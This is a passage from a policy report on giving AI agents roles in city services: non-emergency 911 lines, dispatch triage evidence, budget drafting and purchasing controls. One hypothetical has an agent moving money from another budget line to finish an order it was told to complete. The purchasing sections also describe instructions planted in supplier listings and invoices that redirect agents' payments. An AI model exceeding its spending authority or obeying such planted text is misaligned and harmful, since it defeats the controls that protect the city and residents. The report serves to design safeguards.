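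The call-taker then classifies the problem, often by asking scripted questions. Arlington County's *Arlington Launches New 911 Call Protocols for More Effective Response* describes a set of scripts for medical, fire and police calls. The answers help determine the call's priority. Salt Lake City's police use three priority levels, and KSL's *'Why aren't you here?'* found that response times there often disappoint residents. Finally, a dispatcher assigns a unit.

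Dispatch software already estimates where the caller is, turns answers to scripted questions into a code, and suggests the nearest suitable unit. Most of these steps follow fixed rules, and a person can override them. An agent that talks to callers or interprets what they say is less predictable.

The safeguards that suit permit decisions work badly for emergency dispatch. Nobody can appeal while waiting for an ambulance, and a successful complaint afterwards won't undo a death. EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026) reports that the settlement is confidential, which limits what the public can learn from the case. Dispatch decisions also affect other callers more than permit decisions affect other applicants, because an ambulance sent to a false alarm isn't available for other calls.

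### Agents on the non-emergency line

The emergency call center in Arlington County, Virginia, took 264,414 administrative calls and 78,552 emergency calls in 2022. Kane, the center's operations manager, estimates in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* that fire-alarm notices and private towing alone took up three hours of each shift.

In 2023 the county began using Amazon software to answer its non-emergency line. A greeting tells anyone with an emergency to hang up and dial 911, then asks for the reason for the call. The software compares the reply with phrases collected from earlier callers. If the reply matches a topic such as storm damage, the software asks the caller to confirm it, offers to text a link to the right web page, and ends the call. Callers who decline go into the queue for a call-taker. This system is closer to a voice-operated menu than to an AI agent,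 but the county was also preparing a bot that would hold a conversation and answer questions using public web pages.

The software recorded 74,601 of these interactions between May 2024 and February 2025, or about 285 a day. Arlington County's *Next Generation 9-1-1* (2025), an award entry, also reports 829 fewer hours of administrative phone time in the first quarter of 2025. The software wasn't the only cause, because the county had also hired a company to handle towing notices, which removed more than 25,000 calls a year. Neither document includes the number of callers who went on to speak to a call-taker, or the number who had an emergency that the software missed.

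Other centers also mostly publish call volumes. Police1 reports that an agent in Sparks, Nevada, answered 25 percent of non-emergency calls in its first two weeks, or about 1,500 calls and 50 hours of talk. An agent in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Boulder's police announced an agent for their non-emergency line in October 2026 (*Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*). Austin has been testing an assistant that takes non-emergency police reports and can ask an officer to call back (Government Technology, *Beyond Limits*).

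The Salt Lake Valley Emergency Communications Center may have the largest of these projects. It receives about 850,000 calls a year, 600,000 of them non-emergency, and officials say 70 percent of those involve routine questions. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reported that the center would launch an agent on December 4, 2026, after inviting residents to try it. The agent supports 30 languages, and the center's director says its settings make it "very sensitive" to any sign of an emergency.

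In Volusia County, Florida, a caller reported a crash with no injuries, but when a passenger mentioned chest pains, the agent transferred the call to 911 without human intervention, ClickOrlando (2025) reports. One supervisor now oversees the agent's calls, according to Police1, and several dispatchers have moved to emergency work. Successful transfers are easy to find because they reach a 911 dispatcher, but a missed emergency looks like any other completed call until somebody checks what happened to the caller.

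### Counting missed emergencies

Salt Lake City's own 911 bureau, which is separate from the valley's center, answered 653,018 calls in 2024, according to Salt Lake City (2025). Only about 30 percent of its calls are real emergencies, KSL NewsRadio's *911 calls in Salt Lake may get an AI assist* (2025) reports, which leaves roughly 450,000 others. Suppose an agent handled 30 percent of those, or 135,000 a year. Assume also that 0.5 percent of its calls hide an emergency and that it detects 98 percent of them. Both rates are assumptions, because no center appears to have published real ones. The number of missed emergencies is then:

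135,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.98) = 13.5

So the agent would miss 13 or 14 emergencies a year. The table shows how much this depends on the assumed rates.

| Calls that hide an emergency | Missed at 90% detection | Missed at 98% | Missed at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 68 | 13 or 14 | 3 |
| 2% | 270 | 54 | 14 |

Small trials can't establish the detection rate. Fairfax County, Virginia, ran its agent for about two hours in August 2025, and the agent handled almost 150 calls, according to WTOP's *Fairfax Co. pilots AI for nonemergency 911 calls* (2025). At the assumed rate of 0.5 percent, that many calls would contain less than one hidden emergency on average. The county also limited the test to calls that needed no police, fire or medical response (Fairfax County, 2025). This was a sensible way to protect callers, but it left little chance to learn about missed emergencies.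 A planned second phase would include calls that need a non-emergency dispatch.

To be 95 percent confident that an agent misses fewer than 2 percent of hidden emergencies, a center would need to see it catch about 150 in a row. Collecting that many would take around 30,000 ordinary calls. Staff can test the agent sooner by placing calls with actors who whisper, speak with different accents, or mention chest pain only after a long complaint about parking. After launch, the center can check whether anyone whose call the agent completed dialed 911 within the next day. It should also have staff listen to a random sample of completed calls, since some people never call back.

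Call-takers miss emergencies too. If they would have missed 1 percent of the 675 hidden emergencies in this example, the agent adds about seven misses a year. It also saves about 4,500 staff hours, at two minutes a call. The arrangement could well save lives overall if call-takers use those hours to answer 911 calls sooner, but callers bear the added risk for little benefit if the city uses the hours to leave jobs vacant.

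### Alerts that changed little

An agent that advises dispatchers might seem safer than one that acts. The best-known trial of that approach is several years old and used a speech model built for one task. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how software listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Each second, the model estimated the chance that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

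The researchers randomized 5,242 calls this way. They analyzed the 654 that met their criteria, including a cardiac arrest confirmed by a national registry.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, even though the software recognized 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognized 77.5 percent. If dispatchers in the group that saw alerts had followed every one, they would have recognized 22 more arrests, and recognized the others about 20 seconds sooner.

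Dispatchers had some reason to hesitate, because about 82 percent of the alerts were false. The design also made a benefit hard to detect. Blomberg and colleagues planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5 percent of the cardiac arrests in the analysis, so alerts could add at most 9.5 points. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with a change between a loss of about two points and a gain of about seven.

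The trial therefore shows that accurate software can leave dispatchers' results almost unchanged, not that alerts are useless. It also supports letting software act. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that treating every alert as a cardiac arrest would have increased ambulance dispatches with lights and sirens by only 2.7 percent, an increase many cities might accept.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, reports that dispatchers still fail to recognize up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call. It concludes that machine learning has clear potential, based partly on an analysis of 108,607 past calls from Copenhagen. But the trial shows that better recognition on past calls does not necessarily change what dispatchers do on live ones.

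Studies of language models show a similar gap. Christopher Williams and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 pairs of records from emergency department visits and asked which patient was more urgent. It chose correctly in 89 percent of 10,000 pairs. On a smaller set, it scored 88 percent and a doctor scored 86 percent. But clinicians had written those records and had already worked out which facts mattered.

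Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) tested how language models perform when ordinary people supply the facts. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or their usual source. Participants had to decide what to do, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance. By themselves, the models chose the right course 56 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People using the models chose the right course less than 45 percent of the time, no better than the control group. These users often left out important details or misunderstood the advice.

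The models in both studies are now old, and current ones would probably do better. A dispatch center should still test an agent in conversations with people, because tests on written summaries leave out the hardest part of the job. No randomized trial of a language-model agent on a live emergency line appears to have reported results.

### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle's fire department began using software from Corti, which developed the Copenhagen model, on all medical 911 calls in December 2023. *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department did so without telling the public or going through the review that the city's surveillance ordinance provides for. The software has prompted dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line for less serious problems. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that demand was rising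 faster than the department could handle and that dispatchers make the final decision. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged a gap in how the department tracks those calls.

That gap matters more than the dispatcher's formal power to decide. Automation bias may lead dispatchers to accept a wrong prompt, and the department can't tell how often they do so unless it knows what happened to the callers. Officials have since considered tracking ambulance waits, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026).

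In 2019 a Seattle technology officer warned the department that AI on medical calls could be biased, and recommended precautions that included a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that little came of those recommendations. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the officer's memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts have now called for the city to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

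Overall accuracy could easily hide the problem the officer described. In the Salt Lake City example, suppose people with a particular accent make 5 percent of the 675 hidden emergency calls, or about 34 a year. If the agent detects only 90 percent of those calls, it misses three or four a year instead of about one. That difference would be too small to notice in the annual total, so the center needs test calls for each group.

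Salt Lake City handled disclosure better. When its 911 director presented the AI proposal in June 2025, a council member asked for a public announcement to avoid confusion (Salt Lake City Council, 2025).

### What false alarms cost

Seattle's prompts can delay care for someone who needs it, whereas gunshot detectors can send officers out unnecessarily. Microphones pick up a loud noise, software estimates where it came from, and the company's staff listen to the recording before alerting the police. Although people take part, the alerts show what happens when a machine can add urgent calls to the queue.

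A 2024 audit by the New York City Comptroller found that officers responded to 940 alerts from ShotSpotter, the city's gunshot-detection system, in June 2023 and confirmed shootings in 122 of them, or 13 percent. Counting only one officer per alert, they spent about 427 hours on alerts they could not confirm as shootings, or roughly half an hour each. Chicago's inspector general found evidence of a gun crime in about 9 percent of some 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021.

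These figures overstate the number of false alarms, because a gunman can leave before officers arrive and nobody may find the casings. The main purpose of the detectors is also to catch gunfire that no one reports. But officers spend time on each alert whether or not there was a shooting, while other people wait. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares estimated that ShotSpotter delayed the dispatch of Chicago officers to urgent 911 calls by about a minute and their arrival by almost two.

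An agent that raises priorities too readily would tie up ambulance crews unnecessarily. Suppose, using invented figures, that it wrongly upgrades 16 calls a day and each occupies a crew for half an hour. Those calls would use eight crew hours, a third of what one ambulance staffed around the clock provides in a day. The accountable official should therefore see how many of the agent's upgrades were justified, as well as how many emergencies it missed.

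### The EU's rules for dispatch software

The EU's AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch or prioritize the dispatch of police, firefighters or medical aid, or to triage emergency patients. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use them must assign competent people to that oversight and assess the effects on fundamental rights.

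These duties were due to start in August 2026. In June the European Parliament (2026) voted to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as dispatch software, and the Council gave final approval on June 29, ComplexDiscovery reports. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises organizations to use the extra time to prepare.

An agent that only gives information on a non-emergency line might fall outside the high-risk list. One that must also recognize and transfer emergencies arguably classifies emergency calls, even though the caller dialed a different number. The Act doesn't bind American cities, but a vendor that sells the same product in Europe will have to produce technical documentation for it. An American center can ask for a copy before signing a contract.

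### Who may raise or lower a priority

The evidence favors giving an agent more freedom to speed up help than to slow it down. When an agent wrongly transfers a parking question, a call-taker loses a minute or two. When it wrongly completes a call about a stroke, the patient may lose the chance of recovery. A center could divide the work like this:

| Action | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Transfer a caller to a 911 call-taker | The agent, at once |
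| Raise a call's priority | The agent, at once; a dispatcher may reverse it |
| End a call on a listed routine topic | The agent, after the caller confirms that nobody is hurt or in danger |
| End a call that might be an emergency | Only a person |
| Lower a priority, or send a 911 caller to a nurse line | Only a person, who records the reason |

The software also has to treat some actions that delay help as lowering a call's priority, such as texting a web link to someone with chest pains, leaving them on hold or asking them ten more questions. If a caller hangs up before the agent has established what the problem is, a person should call back. The agent should transfer anyone who asks for a human, without first trying to answer the question itself.

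An agent can raise a call's priority without sending a unit. A hoax caller might report a shooting at an enemy's address so that armed officers burst in, and this would be easier if an agent could dispatch police by itself. When the agent raises the priority of a police call, it should move the call to the front of the queue and let a dispatcher decide whom to send. A city could reasonably test automatic dispatch for suspected cardiac arrests, where delay is more dangerous and a wasted ambulance trip does less harm.

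Someone also needs to be on duty to enforce the rules. The fence agent in the invented grant stops deciding when Ms. Hagen and her substitute are both away, but a dispatch center never closes. The dispatch agent's grant of authority should name a supervisor for every shift who can switch the agent off and is told immediately about any suspected missed emergency.

Calls must get through even when the agent doesn't work. In Copenhagen, downtime kept the model from processing a quarter of the 226,130 calls received during the trial. Dispatchers could still handle those calls because the model only listened. An agent that answers the phone could block callers when it fails, so the telephone system should send a call to staff if the agent doesn't pick up or respond within a few seconds.

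Staff also need enough capacity to take those calls. In the Salt Lake City example, 135,000 calls a year average about 15 an hour. At two minutes each, they would take up half of one call-taker's time. During a storm with ten times as many calls, they would take up the time of five call-takers. Storms can also cut the power and data connections that the agent needs, so the center should plan its backup staffing for a storm rather than an average hour.

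## Applying the steps to budgets and spending

Finance departments have long limited what employees can spend, so a city can reuse many of its existing rules for an AI agent that handles money. The rules it needs depend on the agent's task. A finance office forecasts revenue, drafts a budget, sends it to the council for adoption, and then spends what the council has approved.

| Task | Who usually has the legal power | What an agent could do | Main danger |
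|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Finance director | Produce estimates for the director to compare with others | The city promises money it won't receive |
| Drafting | Manager or mayor | Assemble requests, calculate options, check totals | The draft narrows the council's choices |
| Adopting | Council | Answer members' questions | Members vote on figures they haven't examined |
| Spending | Managers and purchasing staff, within limits | Match invoices, approve small purchases | Fraud, and small errors that add up |

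Forecasting is the easiest of these to test, because the city eventually learns how much revenue it received. *AI in the Public Sector*, by the accounting firm BDO, describes forecasting in state and local finance offices as still "more art than science". A city can run an agent on past years and compare its errors with those of staff. It should use only years after the model's training data ends, since a model trained on accounts of the 2020 collapse in hotel taxes isn't predicting it. If a hypothetical city collects $200 million a year, a forecast 2 percent too high leaves a $4 million gap, so the finance director should sign the figure and be able to defend it.

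### Why the council has to adopt the budget

An appropriation is legal permission to spend up to a stated amount for a stated purpose, usually within one year. State law and city charters give the council the power to appropriate. It normally has to publish the proposal, hold a hearing and vote. The vote is a legislative act, like passing an ordinance.

The rule against sub-delegation therefore applies fully. A court would very likely strike down a council ordinance that adopted in advance whatever budget an agent produced. In *AI can speed municipal finance, but not own the numbers*, Widigan (2026) accepts that AI can absorb administrative work but points out that it "cannot sit at the council table".

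Some charters put the manager's proposed budget into effect if the council misses its deadline, so a proposal written mostly by an agent could become law without a vote. A city with such a clause could change it so that last year's appropriations continue instead.

### How a draft can settle the result

A council that votes on a budget can still lose much of its control over spending to whoever drafts the proposal. Suppose most members want to spend $10 million on parks, and spending reverts to $6 million if they reject the proposal. If they can only accept or reject it, they have reason to accept anything up to $14 million, which is no further from $10 million than $6 million is. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analyzed this kind of power in 1978. Councils can usually amend a budget, which weakens the effect, but a member who wants to amend it has to find the time and work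 out where the money will come from.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide, which they call formal authority, from effective control over decisions, which they call real authority. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate. She does so when she knows enough to choose for herself. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's proposal, because she might pick something worse. Her expected payoff is:

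E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

E is the chance that the superior is informed, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, and B is the value to the superior of her preferred choice. The fraction α measures how well the subordinate's preferred choice suits the superior, and g(E) is the value she gives up to become informed. The subordinate has real authority in (1 − E)·e of cases.

In a hypothetical budget with 200 lines, council members have time to study 20, so E is 0.1, and whoever drafts the budget is well informed about 95 percent. The drafter's figures then prevail on 171 lines. If the council would have agreed with 80 percent of those after studying them, about 34 lines differ from what it would have chosen. If members had time to study 40 lines, that number would only fall to about 30. They would gain more by choosing the lines carefully, such as by starting with the largest changes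 from last year.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and councils face both at budget time. In their theory, giving up control also has the benefit that subordinates work harder on proposals when they don't expect to be overruled. Software doesn't need that encouragement, but department heads do, and they may put less thought into their requests if they expect an agent to rewrite them.

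A budget proposal should identify the figures and options that came from an agent, so that council members can ask about them. *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026) describes how Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, had ChatGPT turn another county's proposed rules for data centers into an ordinance for Kingsland. The council passed it unanimously months later, and one member praised the work while admitting to not knowing who had done it, according to *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026). The members may have read the ordinance closely, but they could hardly ask about ChatGPT's choices if they didn't know it had made any.

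### What language models do with a budget

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany. On average, the models gave pensions 15.3 percent of the Spanish budget, although European countries spend 40 to 45 percent of their social budgets on them. Housing received 8.7 percent, about four times its real share. The paper suggests that the models reflect public debate, where housing gets more attention than pensions.

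The comparison exaggerates the gap because the real shares add up to nearly 100 percent without education, while the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment. The instructions also mentioned Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, so a model that gave more to housing may have been responding to them. Departing from current spending isn't necessarily a mistake, since a council may want a change.

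The differences between models are harder to explain. Given identical instructions, GPT-4o allocated 7.9 percent to Spanish pensions and Claude Sonnet 4 allocated 25.6 percent. DeepSeek's figure for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 percent across six runs. An official could therefore run a model ten times, pick the draft she likes and present it as neutral advice. These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a city should keep every run and show the council how much the results varied.

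Biased drafts can also change people's minds. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe a 2024 study by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a model. Participants moved toward the model's political leaning even when it conflicted with their original views. Council members could protect themselves by voting on their priorities before they see a draft.

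Better instructions may not remove the bias. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), an economist's study of AI advice to managers, compared an open model before and after alignment. Alignment is the training that steers a model toward values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Afterward, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. Alignment also changed which groups the model put first in ranking tasks. An organization that buys such a model adopts some of the vendor's priorities, and Park argues that its own instructions can't undo them.

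Some of that rigidity is useful, since few cities want a drafting tool that readily produces arguments for skipping bridge inspections. Park's scenarios also concerned management decisions, not city budgets. A finance office can run its own check by asking for one draft that favors roads and another that favors libraries. If the figures barely differ, the office should treat the agent's draft as one opinion and have staff prepare their own.

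### Applying existing spending controls to an agent

After the council adopts the budget, several controls limit the people who spend it.

| Control | How it works for employees | How it could work for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation limit | Staff confirm that enough money is left before they order | The finance system rejects any order above the uncommitted balance |
| Purchasing thresholds | Larger purchases need quotes, then sealed bids, then a council vote | The system caps each order and adds up related ones |
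| Transfers between lines | Managers may often move money within a department, but the council approves moves between departments | The agent may suggest a transfer but can't make one |
| Separation of duties | Different people request, approve and pay | Each step has its own login, and a person or fixed-rule program handles at least one |
| External audit | An outside accountant tests a sample of transactions | The auditor also gets the agent's records and reruns old cases |

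An agent's spending caps belong in ordinary code, like the fence agent's. The ban on transfers is equally important because an agent that can move money between budgets can get around its caps. Suppose a road crew has $3,000 left for supplies and needs $8,000 worth of gravel. A clerk would stop and ask, but an agent told to complete the order might take the missing $5,000 from the training budget.

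Cities separate duties so that a dishonest employee would have to recruit a colleague to steal. Two agents running on the same model don't offer the same protection, because hidden text in an invoice that misleads the agent approving it will probably also mislead the agent paying it. A fixed-rule program that compares the invoice amount with the original order would avoid this problem because it would not read the hidden text.

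### Six orders of $9,000

Suppose a city lets an agent approve purchases up to $10,000 and requires a council vote for purchases of $50,000 or more. Over two months, the parks department requests six orders of playground equipment from one supplier, at $9,000 each. The agent approves each one, and the city has spent $54,000 without a vote.

Splitting an order to stay under a threshold usually violates purchasing rules. Here the separate orders may be innocent, because six park managers could each have needed a slide. A purchasing clerk might notice the supplier's name coming up again, but an agent that handles each request separately has no record of the others unless someone provides one.

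The remedy is a cumulative limit. If a is the new order and S is everything the city has ordered from that supplier in the past 12 months, the system lets the agent approve the order only when:

a ≤ $10,000 and S + a ≤ L

L is the most the agent may approve for one supplier. Setting it just below the council's threshold would stop only the last order, after the city had committed $45,000. A lower limit involves a person earlier, while the city still has decisions to make.

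| Order | Running total | No cumulative limit | L just under $50,000 | L = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | Agent approves | Agent approves | Agent approves |
| 2 | $18,000 | Agent approves | Agent approves | Agent approves |
| 3 | $27,000 | Agent approves | Agent approves | Staff decide |
| 4 | $36,000 | Agent approves | Agent approves | Staff decide |
| 5 | $45,000 | Agent approves | Agent approves | Staff decide |
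| 6 | $54,000 | Agent approves | Staff send it to the council | Staff send it to the council |

The total for a supplier has to include each order when the city places it, because otherwise six orders placed in one morning would all pass before the first payment. It should cover the previous 12 months, since a total that restarts with the fiscal year in July would not add three orders in June to three in July. If several agents or employees can buy from the supplier, they need to share one total.

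A limit per supplier also misses some cases. The same owner might sell through three companies, so the system should combine suppliers that share a tax number or bank account. Six unrelated suppliers might each provide $9,000 of work on one playground, which only a limit per project would catch. A daily limit on everything the agent buys covers patterns nobody anticipated. The Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), the professional body for public finance staff, has long recommended similar limits on employees' purchasing cards, per transaction and per month.

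These limits will also stop legitimate purchases. A city that spends $900 a week on cleaning supplies reaches $20,000 in about five months. For regular purchases like that, the council can approve an annual contract with its own ceiling, and the agent can place orders under it.

### How AI agents behave as buyers

Approving an order is different from choosing a supplier. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents bought meals or contractors' services from agents representing businesses. Every model tested chose the first offer it received between 60 and 100 percent of the time and hardly ever chose the third.

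When the buying agents received 100 search results instead of three, their customers got 4.3 percent less value with GPT-4o, 44 percent less with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent less with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

The researchers also had some businesses cheat with invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors or instructions planted in their descriptions. The planted instructions often redirected all the payments that GPT-4o and two small open models made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time. An agent that resists manipulation can therefore still make poor purchases.

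All of these models now have successors, and the market was artificial. But a supplier that learned how a city's agent behaved would have reason to send a high quote within seconds. A city can prevent this by having the purchasing system hold all quotes until a deadline and release them together. A fixed-rule program can rank the prices, and the agent can check whether each quote covers what the city asked for.

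The choice of model may also affect which suppliers get the city's business. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that the most popular product could differ from one model to another, and that agents sometimes concentrated on a few products. A model update could therefore move a city's orders from one local firm to another even if neither had changed its prices. Staff should compare each supplier's share of orders before and after every update.

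### Current use in city finance offices

There is little published evidence on AI in city finance. ICMA reported from a 2024 conference that few municipalities had begun exploring AI for budgeting. Boulder County (2025), in a presentation on government finance, cites a survey in which one in four public employees used AI at work. Finance and administrative staff used it more than others, mostly for routine analysis, memos and summaries. The same presentation reports that GFOA was concerned about over-reliance on AI.

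*Cities taking cautious stance on AI, panelists say* (Royal, 2026) reports that city governments were still cautious in July 2026, possibly because public opinion on AI varies. OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025) covers national governments' uses of AI, from forecasting to financial management, and calls the impact "elusive". No city appears to have published results for an agent that approves or pays invoices by itself.

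Purchasing has attracted more projects, though few of them involve payments. An OECD survey of AI in public purchasing, cited in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), found that 54 percent of the systems helped with planning before a tender, 31 percent with the tender itself and only 4 percent with operations. Brazil's federal auditors, for example, use a system called Alice to flag possible fraud in tenders for people to investigate.

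### Albania's AI minister

Diella, the most famous AI in public spending, belongs to Albania's national government and has so far awarded no contracts. It started as an assistant on the government's online portal. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the world's first virtual minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella technically "remains a chatbot" and that an actor was suing the government for using her face and voice.

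The purchasing work is still mostly a plan. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of a speech by Rama in November 2026, shows that the state was only ready to start building its new purchasing system. Diella is supposed to collect each company's documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications and evaluation of bids, but the government says people will still make the decisions. The timetable is unclear. According to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister was aiming for autumn 2027, while Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that AI would come into use this autumn.

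Albania amended its purchasing law in 2024 to let AI help draft tenders, run electronic auctions, pause tenders after complaints and monitor contracts. Brojka notes that the amendments don't establish who would be liable for errors or how anyone would monitor the software. Brojka also warns that a system trained on past tenders could learn to favor companies that won them through bribery, and considers Rama's announcements closer to public relations than policy.

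Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Even if Diella worked as promised, an official who controlled its rules could steer every tender at once instead of bribing evaluators one at a time. A city should therefore not let the department that buys control an agent's purchasing rules, and should have an outside auditor check each change to them.

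Ordinary reforms may also do more than AI. By Rama's figures, the share of Albanian purchases negotiated directly, without a public notice, fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year, a drop that can't be attributed to Diella.

### Which payments suit an agent

Invoice matching is the best place to start. Before paying, staff compare the order, the record of what arrived and the invoice. If a city orders 40 chairs at $120 each and 38 arrive, it should pay $4,560 and question an invoice for $4,800. An agent can read invoices in any format and draft the email to the supplier, while a fixed-rule program compares the numbers. Many states charge cities interest on late payments, so every invoice the agent holds needs a named person to resolve it by a deadline.

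Flagging payments for review is also a suitable task for an agent. It can look for duplicate invoices, prices that have jumped since the last order, or a supplier whose address matches an employee's. A wrong flag wastes some staff time but doesn't send money anywhere. As with permits, staff should still check some of the payments the agent didn't flag.

An agent can make small payments alone if the city can get the money back. The formula for escalation shows how much recovering the money matters. Suppose a $10 check catches every error, and a duplicate payment of $2,000 usually costs the city $400 because the city recovers the rest. The check is worthwhile only if more than 2.5 percent of payments are wrong. If the error instead sends $40,000 to a criminal's account and the city recovers nothing, the threshold is 0.025 percent, or one payment in 4,000.

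Criminals often cause that second kind of error by posing as a supplier and emailing new bank details. An agent that reads the city's mail is an obvious target, so it should have no power to change an account number. An employee should confirm any change by calling the supplier on a number the city already has. Crediting a resident's water bill is much safer, because the money never leaves the city's accounts and staff can reverse the credit the next day.

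People should make the remaining decisions. Awarding a contract requires judgment about quality, and losing bidders usually have a right to protest. Sweden bars software from making any procurement decisions. Moving money between departments changes what the council voted for, so the council should approve it.
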